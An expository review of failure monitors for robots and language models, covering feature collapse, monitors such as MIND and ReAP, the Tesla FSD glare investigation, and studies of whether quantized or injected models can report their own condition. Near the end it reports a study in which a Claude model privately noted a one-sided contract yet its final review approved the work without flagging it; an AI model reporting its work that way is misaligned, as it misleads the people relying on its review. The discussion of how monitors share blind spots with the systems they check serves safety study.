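A monitor that reads the network's internal activity has more to work with than a single score. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer uses the final features to choose an answer. If h(x) stands for the final features of image x, a monitor that reads only those features computes some function m(h(x)). If the glass door and an empty corridor have identical features, then:

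m(h(glass door)) = m(h(empty corridor))

When a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features, no monitor that relies only on those features can tell the inputs apart, however much it is trained. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, which researchers call feature collapse.

Ordinary training can cause this shared fault because a network needs to keep only the information that separates the labels in its training data. For example, two numbers might describe each image, one for how much floor is visible and one for how strong the reflections are.

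| Image | Visible floor | Reflections | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Cardboard box | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| Glass door | 0.9 | 0.6 | No |

Visible floor is enough to tell the corridor from the box, so the network can discard reflections without making any errors in training. Without reflections, the glass door has exactly the same features as the corridor. The lost information would have helped the network detect the door and the monitor detect that the image was unusual. This is a common-cause failure, as when a current applied to the premotor cortex both stopped a patient's hand and kept the patient from noticing.

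A common type of monitor compares an image's features with those of the training images and assigns higher confidence the closer they are. In this example, it would assign the same confidence to the glass door as to the corridor. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that feature collapse makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from high-level features. This is true when the collapse is complete, but if the network's features retain even slight information about the reflections, a monitor might still detect it.

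Developers can check for collapse by comparing familiar and unfamiliar images. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) measures how densely the training data fill the region around each image's features. If an unfamiliar image had collapsed onto a familiar one, the two would have the same features and so the same density. So if the densities of the two groups do not overlap, there is no collapse among the images tested. The check does not cover kinds of image that the developers did not think to include, which the robot is most likely to mishandle.

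*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested two remedies. One trains the network to reconstruct its input from the features, which should force it to keep more information. This did not prevent collapse, and some features that were irrelevant to the labels still disappeared completely. The other remedy, a bi-Lipschitz constraint, limits how much the network can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs:

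a × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b × d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between the inputs, and a and b are positive constants. The glass door and the corridor are 0.6 apart in the table, so with a = 0.5 their features would have to be at least 0.3 apart. This constraint reduced collapse. Most of the benefit came from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats collapse as an obstacle to estimating uncertainty.

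### Detecting failure from a robot's internal features

Internal features can still be very informative when the scene is fairly familiar. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called MIND for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

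MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the policy's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers named these features after concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it still fitted on new attempts. To test whether the features affected the robot's behaviour, they held a feature at a high value while one policy, OpenVLA, controlled the robot. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the arm moved in the direction the name predicted.

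During a task, MIND records which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. It raises an alarm when the pattern looks more like past failures than past successes. For example, "gripper closing next" might become active while "gripper near the bowl" is still off. An observer would only see the gripper close short of the bowl, but MIND can trace the error to the policy's decision to close it too early.

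The researchers measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a failed attempt receives a higher failure score than a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In simulation with a policy called π0.5, MIND scored 0.991, and a monitor that used all of the policy's raw activity scored 0.988. MIND caught 99% of failures, with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. The raw-activity monitor caught 95%, with false alarms on 6%. The median delay between the start of a failure and the alarm was 10 steps for MIND and 25 for the raw-activity monitor.

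On two sets of OpenVLA tasks, 29% to 38% of the raw-activity monitor's alarms came before the failure began. For the version of MIND that the researchers had chosen in advance, the figure was 7% to 21% across three sets. They regard MIND's lower figure as an advantage, because a very early alarm may be a response to an irrelevant difference between attempts. But they define the start of a failure by a rule, such as the point by which most successful attempts would have reached the next stage. The policy may have made its mistake before then, so some early alarms could be genuine warnings.

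Results on a physical robot were much weaker. The main version of MIND scored 0.70 on a task with a pot and a stove and 0.60 on a task with cups, and neither score was clearly better than chance. The best version chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task with one false alarm, and its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped it about two seconds after something went wrong, so MIND was detecting failures roughly as they happened rather than predicting them. The researchers blame the short recordings, in which only 9% to 14% of the frames from failed attempts showed the failure.

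MIND also depends on the policy representing the scene correctly. On the stove task, features for holding the pot's lid were briefly active in attempts where the robot never grasped it. If such a false signal lasted, the monitor would have evidence of a normal grasp, much like an examiner who relied on a patient's claim to have raised a paralysed arm. The simulated failures mostly involved familiar tasks with changed objects or starting positions, so they are not a strong test of feature collapse either.

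### Introspective perception

A monitor with its own network doesn't use the features learned by the network it checks. Daftry and colleagues used the term "introspective perception" for a vision system's ability to predict its own failures. Earlier roboticists had used "introspection" for systems that examined the uncertainty of their own outputs, but this monitor estimated how difficult the input was. One network may be unable to estimate the distance to a tree in an overexposed image, but another can still detect the overexposure.

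To train the monitor, the researchers collected about 60,000 images in forests in summer and winter. Stereo cameras measured the true distances, which showed how many of the drone's possible flight paths the main system had correctly labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor learned to predict that number from the single camera's images and the motion between them. In flight, a failure score above 0.5 made the drone move sideways, up or down for three seconds to get a better view. With the monitor, the drone flew more than a kilometre on average before a pilot had to intervene, significantly further than without it. The monitor flagged overexposed images, sudden rotations and open ground unlike the forest it had trained in.

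In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) made the predictions more specific. Their wheeled robot used two cameras to find obstacles, and a separate network monitored this process by examining small patches of one camera's image. For each patch, it predicted whether the robot would miss an obstacle, report one that wasn't there, or get the answer right. A depth sensor supplied the correct answers during training, but the robot did not need it afterwards. The researchers collected data over 1.4 kilometres and found that the monitor was about 90% accurate on average. Its accuracy exceeded 96% when they excluded the 30% of cases in which it was least certain, but a robot in use would still have to decide what to do in those cases.

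Training can introduce a common cause of failure even when the monitor and the perception system are separate networks. Rabiee and Biswas trained their monitor with a depth sensor that works poorly in bright sunlight, so they could not train outdoors in strong sun. The monitor would have had little chance to learn about errors caused by strong sunlight, which can also confuse cameras. They recommend lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as a better reference for training.

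*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) used predictions of perception errors to choose routes. A robot crashes too rarely to learn directly which images lead to crashes. The researchers therefore predicted perception errors from images and used those to predict navigation failures. The robot could then avoid a shiny floor that often causes perception errors, even if it had never crashed there.

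### A separate monitor that looks ahead

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of what the robot's next action will do. The monitor's detector estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. Its predictor takes the movement the policy is about to make, predicts how the detector's summary of the scene will change, and estimates the risk in that predicted scene. Either part can raise the alarm. The predictor works like the forward model in theories of motor control, except that ReAP does not wait to compare the prediction with what happens.

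The researchers compared ReAP with several other monitors, including SAFE, which reads the policy's internal features. Their main score gives equal weight to catching failures early and avoiding false alarms. A monitor that always raises the alarm immediately scores 0.5, as does one that never raises it. The table shows the better of two versions of SAFE. "Alarm time" is the average fraction of a failed attempt that passes before the first alarm, with a missed failure counted as 1.

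| Policy (simulation) | ReAP score | SAFE score | ReAP alarm time | SAFE alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| π0 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| π0.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

ReAP scored highest of all the monitors in all four settings. On physical robots, it did better than SAFE at picking up cubes (0.72 against 0.57) and slightly better at stacking plates (0.82 against 0.80), but slightly worse at folding cloth (0.60 against 0.62). The predictor needed the planned action as an input. When the researchers trained it without that input in the OpenVLA test, its score fell from 0.68 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

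Liu and colleagues also plotted OpenVLA's internal features and found little separation between successful and failed attempts. The plot showed only the two directions in which the features varied most, so the information about failure may lie in other directions, which a trained monitor can find. This could explain why MIND still succeeded on the same policy. The two groups also used different tasks, and SAFE averages several parts of the policy's activity that MIND uses separately.

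These results show that a separate monitor can match or beat one that shares the policy's features. But the main comparisons varied the tasks and policies, not the condition of the cameras, so they did not test whether a separate monitor keeps working when a fault disables the policy. ReAP uses the same cameras as the policy, so if a camera kept sending an old picture of a normal scene, both could miss what was happening.

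### Tesla's blinded cameras

A US investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, centres on the cameras that FSD shares with its degradation detection system, which should notice when poor visibility impairs the software and warn the driver. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a more detailed stage of the investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

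Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. FSD relies on cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can blind. Tesla updated the detection system after the death, but later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

The crashes may be common-cause failures, but the cause is not yet clear. Glare hides a pedestrian but also leaves an obvious bright patch in the image, so a monitor using the same camera could in principle detect the glare. The system might have missed the glare or noticed it too late. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla about the system's design and testing, and is concerned with whether drivers receive a warning in time to respond.

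### Checking against another sensor

A second kind of sensor may still work in conditions that blind a camera. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) bases a safety argument on this idea. It proposes using three perception systems and treating a situation as safe if at least two classify it as safe. If each system misses one danger in 1,000, and their errors are independent, at least two will miss the same danger about three times in a million.

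That figure depends heavily on the systems failing independently. If a tenth of each system's misses came from a condition that affected all three, at least two would miss the same danger about 100 times in a million. The 2017 paper argues that approximate independence is a reasonable assumption because different sensors tend to make different mistakes. Bad weather impairs cameras but has little effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects can interfere with radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it may make a camera miss a real object and lidar report one that isn't there. Their disagreement gives the robot a sign that something is wrong.

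Different sensors can still share faults elsewhere in the system. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives software and calibration faults as examples. Software may freeze or delay the data before the robot combines it. A calibration fault makes the robot misjudge where a sensor is or which way it points. If a camera were knocked two degrees out of line, the robot would place an object 20 metres away about 70 centimetres to one side of its true position, even though the camera itself was working properly.

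Disagreement between two sensors also does not show which one is wrong. In June 2025 the Japanese lunar lander Resilience hit the Moon too hard after its laser range finder began giving wrong altitudes. A robot that always trusted its laser over its camera would have no protection against such a fault.

### Checking against time and motion

A robot can test its perception without another sensor if it has rules for how the scene should change. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a monitor that applies such rules to a perception network's output. In one simulated test, a car turned a corner into low sun and its network stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian. FAME raised an alarm because someone that close could not have disappeared without leaving the monitored area.

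Across 100 difficult scenarios, the network failed silently 31 times and FAME caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 99%. The researchers attribute the two misses to a gap in the rules they had written, not to the monitor, but the car would be in the same danger. The rule about disappearing objects also works only if the network has already detected the object, so it would not help the delivery robot, whose network never detected the glass door.

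A robot can also move to test itself. Dirt on a lens stays in the same place in the image when the camera turns, while a rock in the scene shifts. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) developed a method that chooses movements to reveal such differences. They tested it on a simulated spacecraft that used one camera to navigate around an asteroid. The possible faults were a damaged camera, excessive rotation, and a view with too little visible detail.

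The spacecraft calculates six measures of image quality and motion, such as the numbers of recognisable points and of pixels that stay still. For each possible fault, it predicts what those measures would be after a given movement. It favours movements for which the predictions differ most, but penalises those that stray too far from its planned path. It then moves, compares the actual measures with the predictions, and updates the probability of each fault.

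As a simplified example, suppose a damaged lens and a featureless view are equally likely. The spacecraft could hold still or turn, then check for pixels that do not change.

| Movement | Chance of unchanged pixels if the lens is damaged | Chance if the view is featureless | Probability of damage after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 56% |
| Turn | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% |

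Holding still would tell the spacecraft almost nothing, while turning would nearly settle the question.

Every method tested, including simple thresholds, identified severe simulated faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the method that chose its movements succeeded when the faults were mild. Random movements did not work as well, so the benefit came from choosing informative ones.

The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that this fault is on the list of possible faults. Its predictions also depend on an estimate of the spacecraft's position and orientation. In the simulation, the camera helps provide that estimate, so a camera fault could distort both the prediction and the image, and the two might then agree despite the fault.

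### Do the monitor and the network fail on the same images?

A monitor's measured miss rate on real failures, such as FAME's two misses out of 31, already includes any failures that blind both the monitor and the system it checks. But the overall rate doesn't show whether the misses share a cause with the failures, or how the monitor would do if such causes became more common. To find out, researchers would have to compare its miss rate for faults in the parts it shares with the system to its miss rate for other faults. No test of the monitors described here has made that comparison.

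The closest evidence comes from backup networks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) measured how often the errors of different perception networks coincided. Its preliminary results suggest that developers cannot assume the errors are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. The researchers caution that this may not apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. A monitor might also succeed where a backup network would fail, because it only has to recognise that an image is difficult, not find the obstacle in it.

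### Shared or separate features

Sharing features adds little computing time. In Liu and colleagues' speed test, the policy took 67 milliseconds to produce an action, and adding SAFE made no measurable difference. ReAP's detector needed about 10 milliseconds, although it could run on a separate computer without waiting for the policy. Shared features can also reveal a decision before the robot acts on it. MIND's named features give engineers some idea of what went wrong, but these explanations are unreliable and identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA attempts.

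A monitor that reads a network's features risks feature collapse, and it may also stop working properly when developers retrain the network, because the features can change. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, avoid this dependence with a monitor that judges conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. It learns readable rules about when a perception system is reliable, and developers can update them after retraining. On the driving data they tested, it improved safety more than other recent monitors while still letting the car operate. But if the monitor measures image contrast from the same camera the network uses, a lens fault could affect both.

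Which design is better depends on what fraction of failures have a shared cause. Suppose a monitor with shared features misses 5% of ordinary failures and every failure with a shared cause, while a cruder separate monitor misses 15% of both kinds. If a fifth of failures have a shared cause, the monitor with shared features misses 24% overall, so the separate monitor is better at 15%. The two are equal when about 10.5% of failures have a shared cause.

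A robot could also use both monitors and stop when either raised an alarm. If their remaining misses were independent, together they would miss 3.6% of failures in this example, although the robot would stop unnecessarily more often. To choose between these designs, developers need to know how often shared faults occur and how each monitor responds to them. Road tests may contain too few such faults to show this, but developers can create them by freezing frames, shifting a camera or adding glare.

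## Language models asked whether they have been degraded

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) degraded four language models in a known way and asked each one about its condition. They borrowed the experiment from neurology, where an examiner asks a patient whether anything is wrong with an arm.

### A known deficit

A language model's abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Developers often store each weight with 16 bits. To save memory, they can quantize the model, which means rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values that can be stored with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow 16. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.7 and 0.7. With four bits, the available values are about 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With eight bits, they are about 0.0055 apart, and the same weight becomes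 about 0.231.

Quantization is a more controlled kind of damage than a stroke. Researchers know exactly which numbers they changed, they can compare the damaged model with an intact copy, and the prompt contains no information about the change.

Izawa and colleagues used three methods to make 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models whose weights are public. Round-to-nearest (RTN) rounds each weight to the closest available value, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to limit the effect of the rounding. The table gives the change in each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

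| Model | 16-bit score | 8-bit GPTQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit RTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −2.5 | −43.3 |

At 8 bits, only one version lost more than half a point. This was Gemma with AWQ, which lost 18.8.

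### The models' answers

The researchers asked each model whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether the weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They put each question in 240 different ways, varying the wording and the order of the options. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first.

In one condition, the model saw only the question about whether it had been degraded. In the other, the conversation already contained its answer to an ordinary question, so it could inspect its own work, as some patients have done by watching video of themselves.

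The models did not answer reliably in either condition. The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the 16-bit ones. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantization methods. Even Qwen3-8B's change is weak evidence of awareness, because a disturbance can also shift a model's answers to unrelated questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that adding a pattern to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

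### Linear probes

The models might have failed because quantization left no trace they could detect, or because they did not report a trace that was there. Izawa and colleagues looked for one with linear probes. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a hidden state for every token (a word or part of a word). A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers without changing the model. For each possible answer k, it multiplies the numbers in the hidden state h by a set of learned weights, adds up the results and adds a constant:

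score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

A linear probe outputs the answer with the highest score. Because its calculation is simple, it works only if the information is easy to extract.

The researchers ran the same prompts through the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model, using GPTQ, and trained probes to tell which version had produced a hidden state. They tested the probes on held-out prompts. Before the first quantized layer, a probe on the last token's hidden state was right 33.3% of the time, which is chance. Just after that layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time. Its accuracy fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%.

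Generated text gave a very different result. The researchers had each version answer 3,000 questions, fed the answers to the 16-bit model, and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. The probes were right less than 40% of the time about which version had written an answer. For Gemma, they recognised 48% of the 4-bit answers but 30% of the 8-bit ones.

The text did contain some evidence of damage, however. Even after being trained to judge single answers, the 16-bit models identified an answer's source only 35% to 39% of the time. But when the models saw answers to the same question from all three versions, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. A clumsy answer may come from a damaged model or a hard question, and a normal answer to the same question helps to tell which. The quantized models had no normal answer to compare with when they inspected their own text.

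The rounding errors are the same every time a model runs, so they probably shift its hidden states in a consistent way that a classifier can learn from thousands of labelled examples. This makes the nearly perfect result from hidden states less surprising. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed how little a model needs for a probe to succeed. They disturbed a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then compared a probe's prediction of which sentence it was with the model's own answer. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

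| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network with random weights. Information that a probe can find may therefore have no effect on what the model does. In blindsight, the unreported information does guide the person's guesses. Izawa and colleagues did not test whether the traces of quantization had any effect in their models.

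### Training the models to report their bit-width

The researchers next tried to teach the models to report these traces. They attached the same adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed, to all three versions of a model and trained it to give the correct bit-width. Each version received the same prompt, so only its internal state could reveal the answer. As a check, they trained adapters on three identical 16-bit copies with different labels, and accuracy never rose above chance.

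When there were real differences to detect, the adapters exceeded 90% accuracy within 600 training steps and reached 100%, even for questions worded in new ways. The 4-bit versions did as well as the others, so this much damage does not prevent a model from reporting it.

This ability did not extend to other quantization methods. The adapters were trained on GPTQ models, and when the researchers attached them to 8-bit models made with AWQ or RTN, the models always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers kept GPTQ but changed how many weights it rounded as a group. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. After training, the models answered yes more often when asked whether they were modified or quantized, but they did so at 16 bits as well as at 8 and 4.

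The adapters had therefore learned to match particular patterns to labels, but not what the patterns had in common. Robot monitors that read internal features can fail for a related reason when retraining changes those features. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorise its normal internal state and report any departure from it. This would be a comparator that uses the undamaged state as its expectation. It might detect new forms of damage, but it would have to ignore ordinary changes in internal state between prompts.

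### How well the analogy with anosognosia holds

The 16-bit models could not reliably report their condition either, so they had no such ability to lose. A person who has a stroke, by contrast, can lose a working ability to tell whether an arm has moved. Izawa and colleagues accept this difference and say that language models probably never developed the monitoring that brain damage disrupts in people. Their result is therefore not evidence of a common-cause failure. To find one, researchers would need a model that describes its condition accurately when intact, and then show that the same damage impairs both its performance and its descriptions.

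Izawa and colleagues define anosognosia as a mismatch between perceived and actual abilities, but they asked the models about their weights. Doctors ask patients about abilities, such as whether they can lift an arm, rather than how many neurons they have lost. An 8-bit model whose scores have not changed has no obvious deficit to notice, and if it says that nothing is wrong, it is right about its abilities.

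A closer test would ask a model how many problems it expects to solve, before and after quantization. The 4-bit RTN version of Qwen3-32B would be a good subject, since it lost more than half its score. If it still predicted the intact model's score, it would resemble a patient who says she can clap. Even then, it might not have discovered the loss, as in Levine's theory, because a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier failures.

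### A model that noticed a problem and approved the work

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) compares a different failure to anosodiaphoria (indifference to an admitted deficit). Fukui, a psychiatrist, planted contradictions between distant sections of four long documents and had ten language models review the documents. Either one copy of a model read the whole document, or five copies each reviewed different sections and the system combined their work into one report. Dividing the work made the contradictions much harder to find. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning missed 23% of them when it worked alone and 74% when five copies shared the work.

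In one of the shared reviews, a copy of Opus 4.7 wrote privately that a contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath". The final report mentioned none of the four planted contradictions and approved the work. Fukui argues that "anosognosia" would be the wrong word because the model had recognised the problem but failed to treat it as important enough to report.

The comparison with anosodiaphoria is loose, because the defect was in the contract, not the model. The model resembled a reviewer who sees a flaw in someone else's work and lets it pass. It may not have recognised the planted flaws, because its private note described one-sidedness, and a contract can favour one side throughout without contradicting itself. The system may also have lost the insight when it combined the copies' work.

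The evidence is a few transcripts. Fukui gives no rate for the behaviour because the automated judge meant to detect it was too unreliable. Only 17% to 50% of its flags were correct, depending on its instructions.

A closer equivalent of anosodiaphoria would be a model that correctly reports that it is running at 4 bits but answers difficult questions as confidently as it did before quantization. Izawa and colleagues trained models that could make the correct report. Researchers could test whether such models also become more cautious when quantization has made them less accurate.

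### Evidence that models can detect internal changes

Other experiments show that language models can sometimes report changes to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by "injecting" concepts. He recorded a model's internal activity in response to a word such as "dust", subtracted the model's average activity for other words, and added the difference to its activity in a new conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

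With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. The injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

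If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the answer. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model described seeing a speck of dust and did not report an injected thought. This is closer to a common-cause failure than anything in the quantization study, because the same intervention disturbed the model's state and disrupted its ability to report the disturbance.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an injection requires introspection. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even with "changed prompt" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell changed prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is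 unusual.

That is a good reason not to call the ability introspection in a strong sense, but a failure monitor may not need that kind of introspection. In practice, though, a monitor that confuses odd prompts with internal faults would often report damage in a healthy model.

Even with this general sensitivity, the models that Izawa and colleagues tested did not detect quantization. Yet two of the same models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, can detect other meaningless disturbances. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models two sentences and disturbed their internal activity during one, either by adding random noise or by setting some values to zero. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most always did.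 With only one sentence to judge, most models still reported strong disturbances, although Llama-3.1-8B did less well. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time.

The models may have detected noise because it affected only one sentence, which they could compare with the unaffected rest of the prompt. Quantization affects the processing of every word, including the question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some support for this. It traces reports of internal changes to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. When the researchers directed these heads to a different position, the model reported the change there instead. A mechanism that picks out one position would detect little if every position had changed in the same way.

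The noise may also have been a stronger disturbance than the rounding. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by quantizing a model only while it reads one sentence, or by adding the same noise throughout the conversation. If models noticed the brief quantization but missed the constant noise, the better explanation would be that they lacked a normal state to compare with.

Models can sometimes also report lasting changes to their weights. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much one of them cared about the noise or price of a washing machine. They never trained the model to describe these preferences. Early in training, its choices matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions matched its choices poorly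 (0.25). Later in training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

As the descriptions improved, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this let the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words use it. However, information in early layers is not always reportable, since traces of quantization were present from the first quantized layer and the model could not report them. The difference may be that the model's choices depended on the preferences, while none of its tasks required a record of its rounding errors.

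*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports mixed evidence on whether models have special access to their own states. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use information that an outside observer would not have. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

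How researchers ask also matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion weights could detect earlier injections, but that its ordinary answers hid much of this ability until the researchers improved the prompt. Izawa and colleagues varied their wording but always required an immediate answer, and tested no model with more than 32 billion weights. A larger model, or one that could first work through some problems and examine its mistakes, might do better.
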